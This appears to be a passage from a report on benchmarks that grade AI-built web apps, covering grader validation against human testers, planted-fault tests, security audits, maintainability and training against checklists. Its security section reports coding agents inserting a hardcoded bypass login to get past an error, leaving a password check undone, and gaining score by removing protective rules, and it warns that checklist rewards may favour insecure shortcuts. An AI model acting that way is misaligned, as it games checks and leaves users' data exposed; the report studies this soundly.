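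Fable 5.2's score is 21.75 points above the best one in the March paper, but this difference doesn't measure progress exactly, because Vals AI changed the grading on 23 November 2026. Some of the changes lower scores and others raise them:

- A workflow now passes only if every substep succeeds. In the example with five workflows, this change alone would lower the score from 60% to 20%.
- A second judge model reviews each failed check, and the failure counts only if the recorded evidence supports it. This removes some false failures.
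- Vals AI corrected or deleted test steps that were impossible to complete or open to more than one reading.
- A newer model and a newer version of Browser Use now test the apps.

The tasks and specifications stayed the same. Vals AI regraded the apps that models had built under the previous version and reports that all scores fell. The stricter rule therefore lowered scores more than other changes raised them. Fable 5.2 would probably have scored above 83.52% under the old grading, so progress since March is likely larger than 21.75 points.

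None of the 16 models from the March paper is on the December leaderboard, so no model has published scores under both gradings that could be used to compare the two lists. Tran and colleagues released the apps that those models built, so Vals AI could run the new grader on them and measure the improvement.

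## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

Vals AI added a second judge to Vibe Code Bench because browser agents sometimes mark working features as failed. Benchmark makers measure how often this happens by having people repeat the grader's checks. The comparison gives the rates of false failures and false passes, which readers can use to estimate how far a published score is from the actual share of working features.

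### Comparing the grader with people

A good validation has five steps:

1. The benchmark's maker picks a sample of generated apps, built by several models and of varying quality.
2. The grader checks these apps as usual.
3. People run the same checks by hand. They work blind, which means that they know neither the grader's verdicts nor which model built the app.
4. At least two people cover each check, and the maker records how often they disagree and settles the differences.
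5. The maker counts how often the grader and the people both pass an app, both fail it, or disagree in either direction.

For *MiniAppBench*, four experts each judged 549 apps, 183 from each of three models. The table compares their combined verdicts with the grader's for the apps that Gemini 3 Pro built.

| | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts passed | 83 | 9 | 92 |
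| Experts failed | 8 | 83 | 91 |

The grader agreed with the experts on 166 of the 183 apps, or 90.7%. It wrongly failed 9 of the 92 working apps (9.8%) and wrongly passed 8 of the 91 broken ones (8.8%). Its *sensitivity*, the share of working apps that it passed, was therefore 90.2%, and its *specificity*, the share of broken apps that it failed, was 91.2%.

These figures are calculated as if the experts were always right. If the experts miss a fault that the grader finds in the code, such as the wrong formula in the gravitation app, the grader's correct verdict counts as a false failure in the table.

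### Cohen's kappa

The share of agreement can be misleading when most apps deserve the same verdict. If 90% of apps work, a grader that passes every app without opening it agrees with people 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of apps on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each passed apps at random at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

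In the table above, the experts passed 92 of 183 apps and the grader passed 91. By chance, both would pass an app with a probability of (92 ÷ 183) × (91 ÷ 183) ≈ 0.25, and both would fail it with the same probability. So pₑ ≈ 0.50, and

κ = (0.907 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.81.

The grader that passes everything has pₒ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

The grader agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. Kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.85 for the apps built by GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for those built by GLM-4.7. The experts' agreement with one another, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.89.

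However, kappa depends on the share of apps that work. The experts passed 92 of the 183 apps for each of the three models, although GLM-4.7 passes 18% of all MiniAppBench tasks and GPT-5.2 passes 45%. The team must have selected the samples so that about half of the apps worked. If only 10% had worked, the same error rates would have given 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.62. Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their samples have similar pass rates.

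### Four model graders on the same checks

For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues compared four grader models with human testers on individual substeps. Three models had built 18 apps from six specifications, with 1,401 substeps in total. Two testers from a pool of three carried out every substep by hand on each app. They practised on a sample question and followed the same written instructions. They could see the app but not its code or the browser's error messages. Each grader model then operated the browser agent once per app.

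| Model grader | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The people agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of substeps, depending on the pair. Three of the models came within a few percentage points of that. GPT-5.2 matched people's verdicts less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Tran and colleagues don't explain why. It may have marked almost every substep as failed, which would give this result if people had passed about two thirds of them.

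GPT-5.2's apps scored slightly higher on the benchmark than Sonnet 4.6's, so a model's skill at building apps is a poor guide to its skill at testing them. GPT-5.2 was also the cheaper grader, at about 9 cents per workflow against $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6. A benchmark maker who chose a grader by price or coding ability could have published meaningless scores.

Tran and colleagues report how often the graders and the people agreed, but not how many of the disagreements were false failures. False failures matter because Vibe Code Bench groups about ten substeps into a workflow. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of working substeps at random, a faultless workflow of ten substeps passes 91% of the time under the original rule, which allows one miss, but only 60% under the newer rule, which requires every substep to pass. Vals AI's review of failed checks is therefore much more important under the newer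 rule, but it can't catch false passes because nobody reviews the checks that passed.

The human study also covers only the old grader. Vals AI has since changed the model and the browser tool and added the second judge, so the 86.4% doesn't show how accurate the current leaderboard is.

### Two graders with opposite errors

Without the source code, the browser or the reference, the grader in *MiniAppBench* was less accurate, and the published percentages also reveal which errors it made. The table shows the counts that reproduce them. (The paper's columns for precision and recall seem to be swapped. Unless we swap them back, the number of apps that people passed ranges from 15 to 110, although the apps are largely the same.)

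| Version of the grader | Apps | Passed by people | Passed by grader | False failures | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 183 | 62 | 61 | 10 | 9 |
| Without source code | 167 | 55 | 30 | 37 | 12 |
| Without browser | 182 | 62 | 15 | 54 | 7 |
| Without reference | 163 | 57 | 110 | 6 | 59 |

People passed about a third of the apps in every row. The grader without a browser passed 8%, probably because it couldn't confirm that anything worked. The grader without a reference passed 67%, probably because it had nothing to show which details to examine and accepted apps that seemed plausible. These two versions have similar accuracy, but the first would make models' scores far too low and the second would make them far too high.

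The complete grader made 19 errors, but its pass rate was almost exactly right because the false failures and false passes nearly cancelled out. They can't do so in every sample, because the balance between them depends on how many apps work.

The team's attempt to make the grader less generous had a similar problem. For the 55 graphics tasks, the agent that hadn't seen the request only described the app, and another model compared this description with the request without seeing the app. The table combines the results for 165 apps built by three models. People had passed 56 of them.

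| Grader | Passed | False failures | False passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73 | 8 | 25 | 80.0% |
| Two-stage | 38 | 22 | 4 | 84.2% |

The two-stage grader is more accurate than the ordinary one, but its pass rate is no closer to the human rate. People passed 34% of the apps, the ordinary grader 44% and the two-stage grader 23%. The short description probably leaves out details that the request calls for, and the model that sees only the description marks them as missing. The method is useful for a benchmark maker who mainly wants to catch broken apps, but it would lower the scores of models that build good ones.

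### Step limits

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader makes fewer mistakes when it has more time. The benchmark has 219 tasks, including dashboards, games and 3D simulations, and about 3,000 interaction tests. A browser agent rates each result as full, partial or no completion. People rated 100 samples from each of three models, and the agent agreed with them on 82% to 86% of the samples, depending on the model. Of the 47 disagreements, 38 were between neighbouring ratings, such as partial and full, and nine were between full and none.

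Agreement would probably be higher if the agent gave only two ratings. In WebGameBench, reviewers agreed with the evaluator much more often on whether a game was usable than on its exact label.

Tsai and colleagues also limited the agent to 5, 10 or 15 steps and classified the causes of its errors.

| | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
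| Could not find the element | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Interaction failed | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ran out of steps | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

With a limit of 15 steps, the agent never ran out, but it failed to find the right element more often than with five. Some runs that had stopped at the five-step limit probably continued until the agent got lost. Raising the limit further would therefore help little. To fix the remaining errors, the agent needs a better way to find controls, such as a hint from the source code.

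Tsai and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to these limits rather than to systematic bias in the scores. But an agent that runs out of steps or can't find a button will usually mark the feature as missing. If so, these errors are mostly false failures, which systematically lower the scores, especially for apps with unusual layouts.

### Using the app or judging it from outside

Graders that never use the app are cheaper, so it matters how much worse they are. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 49 apps that Lovable, one of the web builders in App-Bench, had built from feature lists. Three professional testers tried every feature by hand, and a senior expert confirmed their verdicts. The team's agent, AppEvalPilot, wrote 15 to 20 test cases for each app and ran them through the app's interface. Separately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet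 scored the apps' source code and the appearance of their screenshots.

AppEvalPilot's scores for the apps correlated with the testers' scores at 0.85. On average, the code scores were about 2.8 times as far from the testers' scores as AppEvalPilot's were, and the screenshot scores were about 3.3 times as far. The screenshot result is not surprising, because the model had to judge appearance while the testers judged functions. The code result is better evidence that a grader needs to run the app.

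The agent also agreed with the testers on 92% of individual test cases, compared with 76% for Browser Use, the tool behind Vibe Code Bench's grader. But AppEvalPilot wrote the cases, so they may suit its abilities. It also passed too many cases, averaging 74% compared with the testers' 65%. Only about 8% of the verdicts differed, so if both averages cover the same cases, nearly all of its errors must have been false passes.

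One tool built all 49 apps, so the study can't show whether the agent makes the same errors on apps by other builders.

### When people vote for the broken app

Liu and colleagues validated WebCraftBench against human preferences between apps, not human verdicts on single features. They sampled votes on pairs of apps from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected careless ones, and two more people rechecked a fifth of the votes. The benchmark's result matched the human preference in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%.

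Most disagreements were over apps with similar scores. The gap between two scores is in standard deviations.

| Gap between the apps' scores | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps, WebCraftBench and the human vote disagreed on only one, a pair of Sudoku apps. One app had a polished page but crashed when the player started the main game. The other looked sparse, but its game worked. The human vote went to the app that crashed, while WebCraftBench ranked the working one higher.

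The study counts this as an error by the benchmark, although the benchmark was right about functional correctness. The person may have valued the design more or voted without playing, and we can't tell which from the vote. A grader tuned to match such votes would penalize crashes less in attractive apps. Human preference is therefore a reasonable reference for an overall quality score like WebCraftBench's, a third of which comes from appearance, but checking a feature-list score requires people to judge whether each feature works.

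### Planting faults

Human verdicts are expensive, and people miss faults too. A maker can instead plant a known fault in a working app and see whether the tester finds it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR-Bench*, used this method to measure how well agents find faults without any list of features. They built their test in four steps:

1. They collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source projects. A language model reduced a sample of them to 26 recurring patterns, such as a button that has lost its connection to the code behind it.
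2. A model worked such faults into 20 web apps and wrote down the correct behaviour, the visible symptom and the actions that trigger it.
3. A program performed these actions on the intact app and on the altered one. The team kept a fault only if the symptom appeared in the altered app alone.
4. People checked the remaining 103 faults by hand and kept 95.

Each agent could take 300 actions per app. The best one, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, brought 90 of the 95 faults onto its screen, triggered 79 and reported 69, or 72.6% of the total. Of the 26 faults it missed, 21 had appeared on its screen. With a simpler harness, the same model brought 83.2% of the faults onto its screen but reported only 42.1%. The other models tested in the simpler harness reported between 6.3% and 27.4%.

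The typical misses show that an agent can have the evidence in front of it and draw the wrong conclusion:

- A converter to Roman numerals turned 421 into CDXX, which is 420. The agent noted that it worked normally.
- An agent clicked on a contact called Alex John and landed in Taylor's chat. It typed "Hello Taylor!" and carried on.
- A dialog stayed open after the agent had created an item. The agent assumed that this was meant for creating several items in a row.

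Faults whose symptom appears only on a later screen were the hardest to find. Claude Code found half of them, compared with 74.7% of those visible immediately. These faults resemble a filter that works but leaves the user on an empty page, or a post that appears but vanishes after a reload.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GUITestScape*, found a similar pattern with 508 faults in 61 Android apps. Their best agent recognized only 57% of the faults, and recognition was a bigger obstacle than reaching the right screen. The team also built a judge that reads a recording of an agent's session, picks the rule that applies, extracts the relevant part and then decides. On a set of faults labelled by people, it confirmed 97% this way, but only 77% when it had to read the whole recording. A judge for a feature-list benchmark could likewise receive one requirement at a time, along with the few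 steps that concern it.

A grader working from a feature list is told what to check, so it should miss fewer faults than these agents. The benchmark's maker can measure the grader's error rate directly by taking an app that passes every check, breaking one listed feature and running the grader on both versions. A pass on the broken version is a false pass, and a failure on the intact version is a false failure. WebRISE and *From Runnable to Shippable* used the same principle, but WebRISE planted only 25 faults, and *From Runnable to Shippable* used only 20 apps, some correct and some broken.

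Planted faults can't replace the comparison with people. They are small edits to apps that otherwise work, whereas a generated app may have a broken login, three missing pages and an odd layout. False alarms are also harder to measure when an agent explores freely. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 made 237 reports, and only 31.2% matched a planted fault. Of the 20 unmatched reports that Wang and colleagues examined, 11 described real faults already in the apps and nine were false alarms. A benchmark that uses free exploration as a supplement should therefore have someone confirm a reported fault before deducting points for it.

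### How the errors distort a score

If we know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, we can calculate the pass rate that it will report:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The term before the plus sign is the share of apps that work and pass. The term after it is the share that are broken but pass anyway. With MiniAppBench's error rates for Gemini 3 Pro's apps, a model whose apps work 10% of the time gets

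0.10 × 0.902 + 0.90 × 0.088 ≈ 0.17.

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% |

Weak models build many broken apps, so false passes raise their scores, while false failures lower the scores of strong models. Together, these errors shrink a true gap of 80 points between two models to 65. False failures also cap scores at 90%, even for a model whose apps all work.

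We can also solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction then raises an observed 82% to 90%. But it depends on the error rates, and a sample of this size gives only rough estimates of them. With 8 false passes among 91 broken apps, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from about 5% to 16%.

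The calculation also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every model. MiniAppBench's results contradict this. With a false-pass rate of 8.8%, even a model that never built a working app would score 8.8%. Six of the 16 models scored less, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.66%, which the formula would correct to about −10%. The grader must make far fewer false passes on such models' apps, probably because those apps are obviously broken, which makes them easier to judge than apps that almost work.

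Equal error rates compress the ranking but keep its order. Unequal ones can reverse it. Suppose that 70% of model A's features work and 65% of model B's do, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of broken features for both. It wrongly fails 5% of B's working features but 15% of A's, because A hides more controls in menus. The observed scores are

- A: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 61.0%;
- B: 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 63.5%.

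B now leads, although A's apps are better. On FrontendBench, the scripts' false passes similarly moved DeepSeek-R1 from last place to second.

A grader could also favour apps built by models in its own family. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, only six of 136 pairs of models changed order, but the scores changed more. The apps' average failure rate on functional criteria fell from 6.3% to 3.4%, so the two judges disagreed about nearly half of the failures. Opus 4.8 ranked first on functional criteria when it judged its own apps, but second to Claude Opus 5 when Gemini judged them. This small change doesn't prove favouritism, since Anthropic makes both Claude models. Gemini also worked from Opus 4.8's exploration, so the test can't detect features that Opus 4.8 failed to find.

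The best protection against grading errors is to measure the grader's error rates separately for each leading model. If two models have close scores, people can regrade the checks on which their results differ.

### What a benchmark should publish

A reader needs these facts to judge a grader:

- *The sample.* How many apps and checks people repeated, which models built the apps, and whether the maker drew them at random or balanced passes and failures.
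- *The people.* How many there were, what experience they had, whether they worked blind, how often they agreed with each other and how the maker settled disagreements.
- *The counts.* The four numbers behind the agreement rate, separately for each model that built apps. A reader can calculate sensitivity, specificity and kappa from them, but can't recover them from an agreement rate alone.
- *The level.* Agreement on single checks and on whatever the score counts, such as workflows or whole apps, because small errors add up under a strict pass rule.
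- *Unfinished checks.* How many ended because the grader ran out of steps or couldn't find a control, and how the score treats them.
- *Known faults.* How many planted faults the grader caught and how often it failed the intact versions.
- *The grader's version.* The model, browser tool, instructions and step limit that the maker validated. If any of them changes, the maker needs to repeat at least part of the comparison.
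- *The evidence.* Recordings or logs of the checks, so that others can dispute a verdict.

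## Software quality that the feature list does not test

Even an error-free grader would show only whether the listed features work. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an app can pass every Vibe Code Bench workflow and still be insecure, badly documented or hard to maintain. They did not evaluate security, readability or visual design.

A benchmark with these omissions is still useful if it states its scope, because anyone who needs a working app must first know whether its features work. An online shop with a broken checkout is useless, however safe and well written it is. Security benchmarks follow the same order. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) reports that BaxBench tests whether a generated server program works and also attacks it, and that the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each model. The omissions become a problem when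 a buyer takes a high score to mean that an app is ready for the public, or when a developer trains a model to raise the score.

### Security

A feature check confirms that authorized users can do something, but security depends mostly on what everyone else can't do, which feature lists seldom mention. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an app whose login looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking the password. The password check was left for later in a code comment, and nobody added it. A tester who enters the right password gets in, so the feature check passes.

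The team collected 9,041 open-source apps that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely. They drew 200 at random from the 984 that were web apps and online. Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every app in the sample. Another agent then tried to confirm each reported flaw, partly with harmless test attacks on the live site, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining flaws.

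The team confirmed 1,186 flaws and traced how each one came about. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one flaw, and the team rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity.

| Cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request never mentioned a necessary rule | 658 (55.5%) | The app inserts outside text into a page without making it harmless |
| The design only had to work in a demo | 174 (14.7%) | The browser stores access tokens in an easily reversed code |
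| Protection did not reach the whole app | 110 (9.3%) | A new access check leaves 11 older functions open |
| A fix for an error weakened security | 100 (8.4%) | A bypass login with fixed credentials gets around a login error |
| The agent left a step to the user | 72 (6.1%) | A backup of the user database ends up in a public code repository |
| The agent postponed a task and forgot it | 50 (4.2%) | The login never checks the password |
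| The agent invented a technical fact | 13 (1.1%) | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| The instructions were insecure | 9 (0.8%) | The agent hides a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher, as told |

In most of these examples the visible feature works. Feature checks can even favour the less secure app. Database rules that are too strict make workflows fail, as they often did on Vibe Code Bench, while rules that are too loose let every workflow pass. A model therefore gains points by removing a rule that causes an error. Deng and colleagues cite a public vulnerability record for sites built with Lovable, where inadequate database rules let attackers read users' data without logging in.

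The audit seems to have missed little. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the audit's results and found no additional flaws. The team did not audit human-written apps in the same way, so the 91% doesn't show that AI-built apps are less secure than others. They also didn't grade the apps against feature lists, so we can't tell whether apps with better features have fewer flaws.

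Andročec's experiment compares security more directly between apps with the same features. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six web apps, including a blog, a shop and an admin dashboard, from prompts that never mentioned security. It then rebuilt each app from the same prompt plus a general list of security requirements. Both versions of every app had the specified functions, so feature checks would have found little difference between them.

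| | Ordinary prompt | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings | 51 | 24 |
| Of which critical or high | 13 | 0 |

The second version had fewer findings for all six apps, and most of the remaining findings were minor configuration problems. But the agent built each version only once, and one person judged all the findings, so these 12 builds don't show how large the effect is in general.

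### Adding security to a benchmark

Deng and colleagues also tested which conditions make a flaw more likely. They chose 70 of the confirmed flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same function again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per flaw.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6-Terra, short prompt | 25.7% |
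| Prompt also asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt also asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The detailed prompt did worst. After reading the logs, the team concluded that the agent followed the instructions literally and used less of its own judgement about security. This matters for benchmarks based on feature lists, since their prompts are more detailed than most users' requests. The cause may be the prompt's technical instructions rather than its length, in which case the non-technical specifications of Vibe Code Bench would do less harm. Either way, a security score depends on the prompt, so a benchmark that reports one should publish the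 prompt's wording.

The easiest remedy is to add a few negative checks. A browser agent can try to log in with the wrong password, open another member's private page by its address, or publish a post that contains a script. The prompt can stay the same, because a qualified engineer would expect an app to withstand all three, and Vals AI applies that standard to unstated requirements. These checks would still miss some flaws. About 77% of the access-control flaws were in server code, and many such flaws can be found only when a tester bypasses the page and sends requests straight to the server.

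Automatic scanners cover more, but each kind finds different flaws. Of Andročec's 75 confirmed findings, 28 came only from tools that read the code, 24 only from tools that probe the running app, and 11 only from manual tests. The other 12 came from more than one method. Only manual testing showed that attackers could exploit the most serious flaw, a fixed secret that let them forge any user's login. The most severe automatic alert was a false alarm.

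The full audit by Deng and colleagues used 2.85 billion tokens for 200 apps, or about 14 million per app. That is less than half of the roughly 35 million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 used to build one app on the December leaderboard. Human review probably costs more, but a benchmark could limit it by having people check only a sample of the flaws that an agent has confirmed. In the audit, the agents reported 2,125 distinct flaws and the confirming agent discarded 838 of them. The researchers rejected only 101 of the remaining 1,287, or 8%.

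There is no agreed way yet to test the qualities that feature lists leave out. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and lists shared security benchmarks among the open research problems.

### Requirements that nobody writes down

Users expect an app to fit on a phone screen, handle a lost connection, load quickly and support several people at once, but they rarely ask for these qualities. A tester who follows a feature list alone on a desktop computer with a good connection won't notice if they are missing. These qualities are easily left out. Almost all App-Bench apps, for example, lacked phone layouts.

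Some suites and studies measure part of what feature lists leave out. When the company Deccan AI compared five app builders, it had people grade error handling, responsiveness (which usually means fitting different screen sizes) and data consistency, as well as functions and looks. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) measured accessibility, meaning how well people with disabilities can use an app, and several properties of the code.

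| Unwritten requirement | Where some of it counts already | A check that would catch a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Phone layout | HTMLBench, whose scripts can resize the window; Deccan AI's study | Repeat the listed checks in a window as narrow as a phone |
| Recovery from errors | MiniAppBench, whose agent tries odd inputs; Deccan AI's study | Cut the connection while the app saves a form. The app should report the failure and keep the text |
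| Accessibility | MiniAppBench's structure score; *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* | Complete a workflow with the keyboard alone |
| Speed | An item on ArtifactsBench's sample checklist, though its judge can't time anything | Load 10,000 records and time the search |
| Simultaneous users | App-Bench, with a few users at once; SWE-WebDevBench | Have 100 scripted users book the last free room in the same second. Only one should succeed |

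Whether a property is worth adding to a score depends partly on how much it varies between tools. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, the average accessibility scores of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf were between 87.7 and 88.4, so accessibility barely distinguished the tools. Reliability issues in the server code varied more, averaging 3.9 per app for Cursor and 1.3 for Windsurf. Most of that difference came from one of the five apps, a task queue, which averaged 11.7 issues with Cursor and 4.3 with Windsurf.

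Simultaneous use looks like a much bigger weakness. *SWE-WebDevBench* (Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi, 2026) evaluated six app-building platforms, and scores for handling concurrent users were as low as 6%. A browser agent with a single session, like the one in Vibe Code Bench, can't detect such faults.

Grading these requirements raises the same fairness problem as vague requests, because the model was not told to meet them. The simplest solution is to state them once in general instructions that apply to every task, as Vibe Code Bench already does for user feedback. To learn whether models would think of these requirements unprompted, a benchmark maker can also have them build a few apps without the extra instructions and compare the results.

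Any check that a browser agent can repeat adds only a modest cost. Vals AI now puts the cost of grading at about $2 per app, so a second pass in a phone-sized window would add roughly $100 for a model's 50 test apps. Load tests need more preparation because a person or an agent has to write a new script for each app's pages and addresses.

### Code that somebody has to change

Two apps can behave identically even if one has tidy code and the other has the same rule copied into 30 places. Feature checks on a finished app can't show this difference, which appears when the owner wants something changed. Evidence from bug-fixing benchmarks also suggests that passing tests is a low bar. *Position* cites a March 2026 note in which the research organization METR reports that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the projects they were written for.

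One way to measure maintainability is to inspect the code. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* counts maintainability issues and measures the share of the code that the app's own tests run. These measures are easy to collect and repeat, but they only approximate how hard the next change will be. Another way is to request changes and see what happens, as ViBench 2.0 does with its series of feature requests.

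Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, do this in more detail. They took 32 app descriptions from WebGen-Bench and extended each into a sequence of ten requests, using features of real websites with a similar purpose. The later requests build on the earlier ones. After each follow-up request, a browser agent runs five tests:

- three on the new feature;
- one on whether the new feature works together with an earlier one it depends on;
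- one on a feature from an earlier request.

Tests that combine new and earlier features had the lowest scores of the three kinds of test. Accuracy also fell for later requests that depended on more or longer chains of earlier work, and runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated. A benchmark that grades only the first build cannot detect these problems.

EvoWeb's main score also accounts for users who give up. Suppose that a user stops making requests after the first result that falls below some personal minimum. Nobody knows this minimum, so the team averages over all possible values from 0 to 1. The score then simplifies to

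Grade = (a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₁₀m₁₀) ÷ 10,

where aᵣ is the share of tests passed after request r, with half credit for partial results, and mᵣ is the lowest share after any earlier request (m₁ is 1). An early failure therefore reduces the credit for everything after it. Over four requests, shares of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 give a Grade of 0.625, while 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 give 0.875, although both average 0.875.

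Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade of the 14 models, 0.694, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.684. A model that passed the same share of tests after every request would need to pass about 82% of them to reach 0.694. Fable 5 also wrote the follow-up requests, which human curators reviewed, and this is a reason for some caution about its narrow lead.

Even EvoWeb doesn't fully test whether code is maintainable. The agent keeps the whole conversation from earlier requests, so it may still have the reasons for code that a newcomer couldn't understand. A stricter test would give the project to a different model or a developer without the conversation. Either test takes far more work than a single build, because every app needs ten rounds of building and testing.

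Saxena and colleagues evaluate more of what a professional team would deliver, using 68 measures that cover product management, engineering and operations. They tested both requests for new apps and requests for changes. No platform scored above 60% on engineering quality or above 65% on security, where the target was 90%. They also found apps with polished pages but missing or broken servers, and large differences in how much human work the apps still needed. The amount of human work is probably the most useful measure for a buyer, since it can be expressed in hours. The study covered only 18 combinations of six platforms and three subject areas, and the team says that larger studies need to confirm the results.

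Islam, Ali and colleagues, in *VibeSWEBench*, likewise combine building from scratch with adding features and repairing bugs.

### Design and user preference

Feature checks exclude appearance by design, although users care about it. UI-Bench compared the appearance of generated sites by asking 194 professionals one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" AfterQuery developed both UI-Bench and App-Bench, and five tools appear in both.

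| Tool | Comparisons won for design (UI-Bench, August 2025) | Points earned for features (App-Bench, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 67.5% | 76.8% |
| Lovable | 54.8% | 25.8% |
| Bolt | 48.9% | 53.6% |
| v0 | 41.2% | 64.9% |
| Replit | 38.9% | 35.1% |

Orchids leads both UI-Bench, which ranks design, and App-Bench, which ranks features. Lovable is second on design and last on features, while v0 is fourth on design and second on features. The products may have changed between August and December, and the confidence intervals for Lovable and v0 on UI-Bench overlap, but the tasks alone give good reason to expect different rankings. Twenty of UI-Bench's 30 prompts were for sites that people mostly read. Jung and colleagues left out logins so that account management wouldn't influence the design votes, whereas App-Bench awards points for them. The team also allowed repairs and a second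 attempt, and showed raters the first version that displayed properly, so unreliable tools lost little.

Arena sites come closer to ordinary use, because voters type the requests themselves and can try both apps. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* collected more than 80,000 votes after its launch in December 2024 and, like DashArena, used the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into a ranking. It is now part of a larger ranking. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page describes the skill it rewards as making an appealing app that works as the user intended.

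A vote therefore reflects functional correctness only as far as the user happened to test it. A user who never reloads the page won't discover that the app loses its data. Votes are also relative. If both apps are broken, one still wins, so a high rank doesn't show that a model's apps work. If both work, the vote depends on design or other preferences. Arena rankings should reflect functional correctness less as models improve, because fewer pairs of apps will differ in whether they work.

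People's preferences can differ from how well an app works or scores on tests. People preferred a polished Sudoku app that crashed over a plain one that worked, and players in 3D GameDev Arena strongly preferred one model's games to another's, although the two models' games had scored almost the same on code tests.

A benchmark can run a preference study beside its feature checks and publish the two results separately. A single combined score would hide the cases that matter most to a buyer, such as an attractive app that loses data. Expert votes are expensive. UI-Bench needed 4,075 of them to rank ten tools, and most of the tools in the middle were still statistically indistinguishable. Arena votes cost less per comparison, but the requests differ from vote to vote and nobody checks the voters' expertise.

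### Training models against checklists

A feature score can also lose meaning over time, even if nobody changes the benchmark. The checks that measure an app can serve equally well as a training signal. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained a model with 27 billion parameters this way. For each training task, they wrote a checklist with weights. After the model had built the app, a separate program built and ran it, scored each item from 0 to 1, and computed

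reward = G × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ).

Here vᵢ is the score for item i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. G is 1 if the app builds, opens and displays, and 0 otherwise. The reward is calculated in almost the same way as a weighted benchmark score. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

| | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
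| Webdev-Bench, the team's own benchmark | 64.8 | 72.8 | 65.1 |
| Vision2Web, another group's benchmark | 41.1 | 62.4 | 62.5 |

The improvement is real, since the score also rose on a benchmark that the team didn't make, but much of it came from more apps running at all. On Vision2Web, which scores an undelivered app as zero, the share of tasks with a delivered app rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. Dividing the scores by these shares gives about 85 points per delivered app before training and 78 after, so the whole gain there came from delivering more apps. The extra apps were probably for harder tasks, which would explain the lower average.

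However, the trained model's lead of nearly eight points over Claude Opus 4.8 on the team's own benchmark disappears on Vision2Web. Some of the lead may have come from training on checklists similar to the ones used for grading, but the benchmarks also test different work, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Training a model to satisfy feature checklists teaches it to build working features, as intended. I worry more about the side effects on everything the checklists leave out. The model gets no reward for adding a password check that no item tests, and a shortcut that makes a feature work but weakens security earns more than a careful solution that fails. I know of no experiment that measures security before and after this kind of training, though it would be fairly easy to run one on WebCoder's two versions.

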